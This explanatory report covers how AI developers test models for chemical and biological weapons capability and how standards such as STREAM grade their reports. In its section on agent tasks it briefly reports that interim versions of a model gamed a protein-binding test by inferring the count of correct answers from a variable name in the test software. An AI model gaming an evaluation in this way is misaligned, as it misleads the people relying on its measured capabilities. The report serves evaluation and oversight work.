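# Reporting Standards for Chemical and Biological Capability Evaluations of AI Models

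## What are chemical and biological capability evaluations, and who relies on the reports?

A chemical and biological capability evaluation (ChemBio evaluation) tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, run these tests around the release of a new model. They publish the results in a model report, which most of them call a system card or model card. Governments, outside researchers and competitors read the report to judge how dangerous the model might be, usually without seeing the test questions. Two developers rarely run the same tests in the same way, and a reader comparing their reports can seldom tell which model is more capable or better protected.

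### What the tests look for

Two concerns motivate the tests, and METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy from a research group that evaluates AI models, describes both. A model might enable a non-expert to develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon, or it might help experts develop one of the most severe kind.

The novice would be making something already known, so much of what they lack is skill. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks is learning hands-on laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Experts already have these skills, so for them OpenAI looks at whether a model can contribute original ideas and help design a new pathogen.

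A threat model makes such a worry specific by stating who might misuse the model, what kind of chemical or biological agent they would use, and which capabilities would help them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with stricter and looser safeguards) contains two threat models. CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon, and whether the model could replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the setting in which people use the model, as well as the attacker and the enabling capability.

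How useful a test result is depends on the threat model. A question about rescuing a failed laboratory procedure helps show whether a model could assist a novice, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Chemistry consistently gets less attention than biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both fields. Anthropic's automated tests in this area are all biological, and it assesses chemistry through expert panels.

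There is still disagreement about how close the danger is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but how much they raise the overall risk is still very uncertain. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 study from the research organization RAND, told Owens (2026) that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Developers often take precautions as though their models had crossed at least one, largely because they cannot rule it out.

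### How developers test

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored by a fixed rule. OpenAI uses 108 questions adapted from a public set called ProtocolQA. Each introduces an error into a common published laboratory procedure, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. A harmless question in this style might describe a student whose DNA-copying reaction yields nothing, list the steps the student took and ask which one went wrong. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and testers can give people the same questions. OpenAI gave its set to 19 scientists with doctorates, took the 80th-percentile score of 54% as its reference point, and reported 41.36% for GPT-6 Astra. However, a correct written answer doesn't show that the experiment would work in practice. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them,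 and OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four it uses for the novice threat. A low score after a serious attempt to get the model's best is decent evidence that a particular kind of help is missing, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a novice would succeed.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a harmful project and judge how much it helps. Anthropic's panel rates this help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could supply. The company also ran a harmless counterpart, in which biologists paired with specialists in using AI had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored only marginally higher than teams of general microbiologists, and graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. Such exercises reveal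 problems that fixed questions miss, such as poor strategy or an error that compounds over many steps. But they involve few people, and those people disagree. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The exercises also lack a control group. Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise thought the task impossible without the model, but no team attempted it that way.

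In agent tasks, the model works on a computer with tools for hours at a time. One such task asks the model to predict which altered versions of the protein shell of AAV, a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, will assemble properly. Anthropic allows up to 24 hours of tool use and scores the predictions against real measurements. It supplies 1,000 unpublished sequences, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. The task involves no physical lab work, and Anthropic regards success as necessary but not sufficient for the capability it worries about. Agents also find shortcuts. OpenAI is retiring a protein-binding test partly because its staff found that interim versions of a model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

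An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers might ask two randomly chosen groups to carry out the same routine procedure, such as growing a harmless strain of bacteria, and give one group the AI model and the other only ordinary internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. This is the most direct measure of what the threat models describe, which is a person doing better because of the model. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory uplift studies could overturn the conclusion it drew from its benchmarks. These studies take far more effort than benchmarks, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. The harmless task is also only a stand-in for a dangerous one, and a study with beginners provides little evidence about experts.

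### From a score to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, such as refusal training, filters on model inputs and outputs, or limits on who has access. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

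OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against the High threshold with four benchmarks and set an indicative score for each, based mostly on expert performance. Astra exceeded three of the four scores after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, so the company treated the model as High and kept the matching safeguards in place. Astra fell short on all four newer tests for the Critical threshold.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. It defines "notable" scores for its automated tests, but it bases the CB-2 decision heavily on what its red-teamers report about the model's ideas, strategy and errors. Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants on one biological design task, but Anthropic kept it below CB-2 because reviewers found that it rarely produced a new idea and presented plans too optimistically. This approach is defensible because the threshold concerns replacing a specialist, whose work involves more than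 passing tests. However, an outsider cannot work out in advance which result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on the successor model but made the same complaint.

Most outsiders see the evidence in the model report, which is sometimes more than one document. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a broader assessment of all its models, most recently the *Risk Report* (2026). Google DeepMind's model cards summarize results, and its *Frontier safety* page directs readers to separate safety reports for the full results.

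Readers use these reports for different purposes. Governments want warning of what a model can do before its release. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI previewed the model's capabilities to the US government, which asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Outside researchers check the developer's reasoning, as in the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Rival developers reuse each other's published results, and Anthropic takes most of its figures for other companies' models from what those companies have published. Biomedical laboratories need to know about access, since they may have to choose between using the general version of a model and applying for a version offered to approved organizations, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

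In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and other outsiders need thorough documentation to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer often cannot recall them.

Their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A complete report lets readers judge a test, but the test may still be poor. For example, OpenAI's account of the revealing variable name candidly describes a flawed test. Conversely, McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic ran a controlled trial of AI help with bioweapons planning for Claude 4, but that such a trial may lose much of its value if outsiders cannot examine the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared that Claude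 4 report with OpenAI's for o3 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample questions and on elicitation, meaning everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models and not how developers tested or described them. Readers use "comparable" in three separate senses, though, and two reports can be comparable in one sense but not the others.

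Scores are comparable when they come from the same test and use the same scale. The closest to a shared scale is a set of virology troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct answers, so which model ranks higher depends on which OpenAI figure the reader uses. Small changes to the test software also affect scores. When Anthropic updated its version, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and a gap of two or three points between two companies' models deserves no more weight.

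A shared name is even less of a guarantee that two tests are comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each run an AAV prediction test from Dyno Therapeutics, but OpenAI gives its model 5,000 labelled examples and web search, while Anthropic's main condition provides neither. The companies also use different scoring formulas. Anthropic considers a result notable if its model beats a simple application of ESM-2, an openly available protein model. On OpenAI's version, Astra scored 0.528 and an ESM-2 baseline scored 0.288, but OpenAI recorded Astra's result as below its threshold of 0.600.

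Conclusions based on different tests can be comparable if they support the same kind of claim. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are close to comparable, since both concern people with limited skills and known threats. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 differ more. A model that greatly helped an expert create a new threat, but could not replace a scarce specialist, could meet the Critical definition and stay under CB-2. Meta's labels are almost identical to Anthropic's but are defined differently. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), CB1 is the spread of medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and CB2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people, whether or not the weapon is new. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google DeepMind's two levels in this area differ only in applying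 to "significant" or "severe" harm, and that the framework does not explain the difference.

Safeguards are comparable if the same conclusion about a model leads to the same protection. This matters because some of Google DeepMind's measures would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations offered similar protection, according to the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Presumably, a determined attacker could otherwise go to the weakest provider. Even within one company, a threshold label is a poor guide to the safeguards applied. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 and 5.1 below CB-2 but restricted their use in biology more tightly than that of weaker models. Fable 5's safeguards changed while its CB-1 designation stayed the same. The model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Constantin (2026), in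 *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August 2026 the company had cut those blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

For a time, the main news in a model report was whether the model had reached the first threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated the agent described in its *ChatGPT agent* card as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice. Several other developers added safeguards that year for similar reasons. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both routinely applying heightened biological safeguards to their strongest models, so passing the novice threshold no longer distinguishes a model much from its competitors.

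The degree of uplift now matters more. In June 2026 Anthropic said its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers would not have learned this from a report that said only "below CB-2". The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, comes closer to measuring uplift. Graders estimated that the teams' work in a planning exercise would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates don't come from a controlled comparison, but they give readers some idea of the size of the uplift.

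Reports also have to show how well a model's safeguards work, because the general public can use the model only with those safeguards in place. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and responded correctly to 99% of safe prompts. Meta claims a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). The gap between 66% and 98% may not mean that Meta's safeguards are better, because a refusal rate depends on which prompts the testers chose and which safeguards were running.

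## Which common reporting formats have been proposed?

Readers need the same details about each figure like these refusal rates to interpret it, and several groups have proposed formats for reporting those details. The oldest is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, it was a short document that accompanied a trained model and covered its intended use, evaluation procedures, ethical considerations and performance under relevant conditions. A developer can write as much or as little as it likes under each of these headings. A card that says only that a model "scored 55% on biology questions" has an entry under evaluation, but the number is almost useless to a reader.

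Later proposals describe in much more detail what belongs under that heading. The most detailed for ChemBio evaluations is STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Governments and research groups have also written general guidance for tests of any ability. All of these proposals and guidance documents are voluntary.

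### How STREAM was written

STREAM grew out of a 2024 checklist for analysing reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, written by one of its co-authors, Luca Righetti of the research organization GovAI. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, drawing on shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, then merged their drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts. These reviewers came from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and had expertise in transparency standards, ChemBio evaluation design or the misuse of chemistry and biology. Including people from the companies helped because their colleagues would have to supply the information, but their comments did not commit their employers to using STREAM.

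McCaslin and colleagues set four goals before drafting their standard. One was that developers should not be able to satisfy it with empty prose, so they asked for specifics, such as the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. Another was to add little work beyond that of running a rigorous test. To check this, they wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

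The team also wanted to avoid prompting developers to disclose hazardous or proprietary information. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it has shown them to an independent body that publishes an attestation stating what it saw and concluded. Finally, the team wanted different readers to reach similar verdicts on the same report. Five people used a near-final draft of the criteria to score two recent model reports, and the team reworded the criteria in response.

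### What the 28 criteria cover

The criteria fall into six categories:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): what the test measures, which threat model it informs and how much a score could prove.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): how many questions there are, what form the answers take, and who or what marks them.
- Model elicitation (3): which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and what testers did to get its best performance.
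- Model performance (3): the scores, their uncertainty and the results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance (5): the human score, or some other reference point, against which to read the model's score.
- Results interpretation (5): what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results, where they disagreed, and how they expect performance to change.

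An ordinary test cannot meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. Three of the grading criteria apply only if people mark the answers, and another three apply only if the developer uses an autograder, an AI model that marks another model's answers. None of these six apply to a multiple-choice test. Three of the baseline criteria are for tests that people have also taken, and the other two are for tests without a human comparison. A developer that omits the human comparison has to justify the omission and provide another reference point. An open-ended test with one kind of grader and a human baseline has 23 applicable criteria, while a multiple-choice test without a human baseline has 19.

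### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a "minimum" and further details for "full credit". For the criterion on test size, the minimum is the number of questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how staff chose the questions. A report gets 1 point for a criterion if it contains the whole minimum and all or most of the full-credit details. It gets half a point for the minimum alone, and no points otherwise.

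A report that omits the minimum for a criterion gets no credit on it, even if it includes the additional details required for full credit. On the uncertainty criterion, for instance, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. A report that gives the number of runs but no such measure gets zero.

Graders apply the first five categories to each test separately and can apply the sixth once to the whole report, so a report with eight benchmarks receives eight sets of marks. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. They included the half-points to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith.

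Adding the points into a single total would be a mistake, because every criterion carries the same weight. A developer loses as much for failing to name the institution that designed a test as for failing to describe its elicitation, although elicitation can greatly change the model's score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* avoids this problem by comparing three developers' reports in a grid that grades each test on each criterion. The grid is more useful than a total because it shows readers which details are missing.

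Scoring also takes more judgment than one might expect from a point system. For that comparison, two analysts graded most of the tests independently and wrote down their reasons. They then met with a third to settle disagreements, voting in a small number of cases. They sent their summaries to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades. The three included Righetti and McCaslin, who had helped write STREAM. Readers who know the criteria less well would presumably disagree more often, so a difference of a point or two between reports scored by different people means little.

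### One document, and a form to fill in

Information counts only if it is in the model report itself. Even if a benchmark's own paper reports a human baseline, a developer using the benchmark has to repeat the baseline and describe the people who were tested. McCaslin and colleagues want all the evidence in one place so that important details do not get lost between documents.

The rule is reasonable for a reader who would otherwise have to find a separate paper for every benchmark. It works less well for developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which describe their evaluations in more than one document. Grading only one document would penalize a developer for omitting details it published elsewhere. Anyone comparing two companies' grades should therefore check which documents the graders read.

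STREAM comes with a three-page template. One part covers details that a developer can give once for all its ChemBio evaluations, such as the threat models, the versions tested, the standard elicitation method and the overall conclusion. The other part covers a single test, and the developer repeats it as needed, noting any departures from the standard method. Much of the template consists of sentences with blanks and forced choices, such as whether the tested version "was / was not identical" to the one released. This format makes omissions more conspicuous, because a developer that tested an earlier version could leave that out of free prose but would have to choose the wrong option or delete the sentence to hide it in the template.

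The template is optional, and developers can rearrange it. McCaslin and colleagues also provide a sample answer for each criterion, most of them about invented models and tests. These answers illustrate exemplary reporting, and many contain more than is needed for full credit.

### What STREAM leaves out

STREAM is for benchmarks, including agent tasks with a fixed scoring rule. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to be useful for red-teaming and uplift studies too, but warn that meeting them would not be enough for those studies. An appendix gives preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies and refers readers to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials. Under STREAM, a developer must say which safeguards were running during a capability test, but the standard doesn't cover how well a released model's safeguards work, including how often the model refuses requests.

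This is a serious limitation as of late 2026, because some of the hardest decisions, such as Anthropic's on CB-2, depend on these methods. A model report could earn full marks for every benchmark while barely describing the exercise that settled the question. One criterion reduces this problem by requiring developers, for full credit on their overall conclusion, to explain how much specific tests contributed and briefly describe any other important evidence. Readers would then at least know that the decisive evidence came from outside the benchmarks.

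STREAM grades only the reporting, so a candid account of a weak test can score higher than a thin account of a strong one. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and say that nobody should use the grades directly to judge whether a model is safe. Specialists with time to read the details can find a test's flaws, but a minister or journalist could easily mistake a high transparency grade for a sign that the model is safe.

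### General guidance for evaluators

STREAM is for developers writing up tests they have already run, while most of the general guidance is for people planning or running tests. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (Paskov, Byun and colleagues, 2025) covers four stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI, the term used in EU law. The suggestions aim at internal validity (the result has the cause the testers think it has), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another team could obtain the same result).

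The RAND checklist, published three months before STREAM, covers uplift studies as well as benchmarks, and only its last stage is about documentation. A developer could plan a test with the checklist and report it with STREAM. Paskov, whose team wrote the checklist, also gave feedback on STREAM. The checklist is intended partly for companies that must evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act, but it is advice, and following it does not establish that a company has complied.

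Governments have focused on tests that software can run and mark. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

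In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft with *Best Practice*. The network is a group of government AI institutes, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes safeguard tests, agent tasks, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it omits even more of what matters for ChemBio decisions than STREAM does.

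Comparisons between models should always use the same scoring rules and graders, but identical prompts and settings are not always fair. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another and reveal little about what the second can do, so testers who want to find the limit of each model's ability may have to adapt the prompts to each one. The International Network therefore bases the degree of standardization on the purpose of the test, and asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually aim to find the limit, so two sound tests may use different prompts, and readers need the records to tell whether one team put in more effort.

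Testers who adapt the prompts risk tuning them to fit the particular questions. The recommended solution is to divide the questions into separate sets. Testers look at a handful by hand, use about 70 to 80% for tuning, and keep 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. This is sound practice, but it leaves few questions for the final score in the small tests that are common in this field. If OpenAI split its 108 laboratory-procedure questions this way, the final score would use roughly 22 to 32 of them, and each would be worth three to five percentage points. The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

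Much of this guidance is about what evaluators should do and keep. For example, they should save full logs and check an autograder against human judgments on a sample of answers. Two teams could follow all of this guidance and still publish very different amounts of detail.

Canada's contribution is more directly about publication. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from the federal department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and belongs to a series by members of the same network. At a minimum, it recommends that evaluators state:

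- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent;
- what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested, with its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

The last item goes further than STREAM, which requires reports to state the affiliations of test designers and graders but has no general criterion for the evaluator's relationship with the developer. That relationship is much less obvious when an outside firm does the testing, perhaps for a fee, than when a company tests its own model.

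ISED favors openness by default but makes exceptions for hazardous test material, methods of defeating safeguards, and questions that could end up in later models' training data. It specifically mentions chemical and biological datasets. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they created and validated it, and may be able to provide invented examples. STREAM similarly requires a sample question, in which the developer can black out dangerous parts. However, ISED's list leaves far more to the evaluator's discretion. One team might describe its methods in a paragraph and another in ten pages, so the list would help a reader notice a missing topic but not a superficial treatment.

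ISED defends this flexibility by arguing that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The worry about gaming seems weaker for a reporting standard than for a benchmark. A company that wants STREAM points has to publish the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and confidence intervals, which readers wanted anyway. Gaming is easier when a criterion applies only "where applicable", because a developer can leave out an awkward feature of its test, and outsiders may never learn that it should have lost a point. The argument about innovation is stronger, because criteria that suit question-and-answer tests may work poorly for new kinds of test.

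*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) is a biology-specific proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers. It recommends reporting one example question per benchmark, redacted if necessary, and full methods for public benchmarks. For red-teaming and controlled studies, it recommends describing participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system. It appeared in March 2025, before STREAM, so the Forum had already endorsed sample questions when three of the leading companies published reports that spring that were weak on them.

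| Format | Author | Evaluations covered | Specific to ChemBio? | Can be scored? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Mitchell and colleagues | Any, as part of a general description of a model | No | No | No |
| Preliminary Reporting Tiers (March 2025) | Frontier Model Forum | Benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies | Biology only | No | No |
| Preliminary suggestions (May 2025) | Paskov and colleagues | Benchmarks and uplift studies, with some advice for other types | No | No | No |
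| STREAM (August 2025) | McCaslin and colleagues | Benchmarks, including agent tasks | Yes | Yes: 1, 0.5 or 0 per criterion | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026 draft) | NIST | Automated benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Best Practice (July 2026) | International Network | Automated tests, excluding agent tasks | No | No | No |
| What information should AI evaluators share? | ISED | Any | No | No | No |

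### Uptake and later versions

As of December 2026, the 2025 version of STREAM appears to be the only one, although *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* was partly meant to inform later versions. There also appears to be no edition for another risk, such as cyberattacks. An extension could draw on the existing criteria, most of which concern matters such as graders, prompts and error bars that are much the same in any field. The chemical and biological content is mainly in the threat models and specimen answers.

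No developer appears to have said publicly that it follows STREAM. This is weak evidence about whether reporting has improved, because some developers may use STREAM privately as a checklist, and a report could meet many of its criteria without mentioning it. But readers cannot assume that a new report follows the standard, so they have to check it against the criteria themselves or wait for someone else to do so.

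*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts standards for uplift studies from fields with a longer history of randomized trials, including medicine and economics. NIST has a separate draft on evaluating uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the European Commission's AI Office, propose PREP-Eval, a general protocol for preregistering an evaluation's design and reporting the results.

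These are separate documents with different structures, so a developer would have to combine several to cover benchmarks, uplift and advance registration. ISED expects report templates to become more common and refers readers to one from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST is also drafting a document on how to describe AI models and datasets, which it plans to propose to private-sector standards bodies as a formal but voluntary standard.

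## What must a report say about how the test was set up?

Before running a benchmark, testers choose a threat to investigate, a set of questions, an answer format, a marking method, a version of the model and how much help the model gets. Each choice can change the score or what it means. In 2025, the answer format alone seems to have made one company's new model look no better at virology than its predecessor.

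### The threat and the type of agent

A report should first link the test to a threat model and to the ability it is meant to measure. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if the report also includes a brief argument that the test measures that ability and states any major limitations. Their sample answer describes a small group of novices with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The limitation it gives is that the virology benchmark does not specifically cover pathogens previously used as weapons.

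If a report doesn't link a test to the danger it is meant to assess, readers can apply the score to the wrong one. In May 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on "creative biology" questions as a weak proxy for inventing new weapons, and said it was unclear what score should count as passing. A reader who saw only Claude Opus 4's mean score of 0.45 might have taken it as evidence about the risk of beginners copying known weapons.

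Chemistry and biology need separate entries, even if the chemistry entry is "not tested". In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, published in April 2025, the section on biological and chemical risk contains four tests, all of them about biology. Anyone who reads the section can see the gap, but someone who reads only the verdict for the combined category, that neither model reached the High threshold, cannot. Skill at rescuing a failed virology experiment is weak evidence of skill at chemical synthesis, so the verdict has much less support for chemistry. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring did include chemistry questions, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

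### Which questions the model answered

A report should give the number of questions, or the number of subtasks for agent tasks. If the testers used only part of a longer test, the report should also explain how they chose that part. Choosing only the hardest questions makes a model look weaker, while choosing those most relevant to the threat can make the test more informative.

The choice of tasks from a benchmark can determine whether a model meets a threshold. Anthropic ran Claude 4 on four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research skills from the research organization FutureHouse: interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. Its threshold was human-level performance on all four. Claude Opus 4 missed the threshold because it reached that level on three tasks but fell well short on figures. Google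 DeepMind used the same benchmark for Gemini 2.5 Pro but left out the figures task. Opus 4 would have met Anthropic's threshold on Google DeepMind's selection of tasks. Both companies named the tasks they used, but readers could not have seen this difference if the reports had given only the benchmark's name.

A test can also change while keeping its name, and few model reports give a version number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering versions of evaluations, changing the first digit for significant design changes and the last digit for bug fixes.

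### Answer format and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio contains practical questions about virology experiments, especially about why an experiment went wrong, and some questions include images. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material. Testers can run the VCT in two formats. In the single-answer format, the model picks the one correct option. In the multiple-response format, it must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

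OpenAI tested o3 on 350 questions in the single-answer format and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, which it recommends, and found a clear difference between them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives these scores, and the table combines them with the expert averages that OpenAI and Anthropic quote.

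| Format | o1 | o3 | Gap between models | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% | 0 points | 40% |
| Multiple response (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | 9 points | 22.1% |

The single-answer format can hide a difference between models because a model earns the point by picking the best option, even if it cannot judge the others. Two models that are equally good at picking the best option will tie, although one may judge the other statements much more accurately.

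The multiple-response format tests that extra understanding and magnifies differences in it. Suppose, for simplicity, that every question has five statements and that a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right 0.81⁵ of the time, or 35%. At 85%, the figure is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so a four-point difference in judging statements becomes a nine-point difference in the score. Guessing also helps far less, because random guesses about five true-or-false statements are all correct only one time in 32, compared with one time in five for a random choice among five options.

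*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the single-answer version may already have been saturated. A ceiling as low as 59% could arise if the remaining questions depended on images that both models misread, or if the answer key contained errors.

The two tests differed in more than format. OpenAI had used an early version of the VCT with a slightly different question set, and a different organization ran the later test. Those changes might explain part of the fall in both scores, but they are less likely to explain why o1 lost 24 points and o3 only 15. Because the models lost different amounts, readers cannot convert a score from one format to the other by subtracting a fixed number.

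OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Readers still needed to know that this was the easier format and might not separate strong models. For full credit, STREAM now requires a developer that departs from the designers' recommended method to say so and briefly justify it. The scores are long out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio recorded 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than for any model it had tested before.

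OpenAI was much clearer about ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench task on laboratory protocols. FutureHouse wrote it as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to short-answer ones and explained that this made the test harder and more realistic. The explanation was important because Anthropic ran the multiple-choice version on Claude 4 a month later. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline, while all but one of the o3 and o4-mini versions scored below the median expert. Both the models and the experts had faced different tasks in the two evaluations, but someone who knew only the name of the test might have concluded that Claude was far ahead at fixing laboratory procedures.

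A report should give the scoring rule alongside the format, including any partial credit and the weight of each part. In Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, a single score covered both designing a molecular sequence and writing a laboratory protocol. Claude Opus 4 scored substantially higher than its predecessor, mostly because it was better at designing sequences. Readers who saw only the combined score could have concluded that the model had become much better at guiding laboratory work.

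### Where the answer key came from

For a public benchmark that the developer has not changed, McCaslin and colleagues require only its name and the institution that designed it. For any other test, the report must give the qualifications and affiliations of the people who wrote the answers or marking rules. If the developer helped an outside firm write them, the report must describe the developer's role. To earn full credit, the report must also describe any quality checks and how the team handled ambiguous questions. In one sample answer, two microbiologists write the rubric, two others check it independently, and the team discards five questions on which they disagree.

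Errors in the answer key artificially limit how high models can score. On several public biology benchmarks, models' results levelled off well below 100%, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a sign of mistakes in the underlying data. Rigid marking also lowers scores, for example by rejecting a correct quantity given in different units. A reader unaware of these problems could mistake a fault in the test for a limit of the model.

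A test's marking rules can be both too strict and too lenient. Anthropic warns that its automated DNA-design test may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically. The company plans to retire the test but for now reports the score with this warning, so readers can give the score very little weight.

### Who or what marked the answers

Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but marking written answers requires judgment. If people mark them, the report should give the number of graders, their qualifications and affiliations, and how the developer recruited them. It should also describe their instructions, how many graders marked each answer, and how they settled disagreements. Readers need to know whether the grading was blind, meaning graders could not tell whether a person or a model had written an answer. Graders who know an answer came from a model may be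 harsher on it or too impressed by it.

Anthropic's private test of weapons knowledge shows what happens when a report leaves out much of this information. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote the test's 33 questions on biological weapons for Anthropic, and outside experts marked the answers using a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic set its threshold at matching or exceeding experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. In its Claude 4 report, the company said Claude Opus 4 had answered 17 better than experts, one fewer than each of two earlier Claude models.

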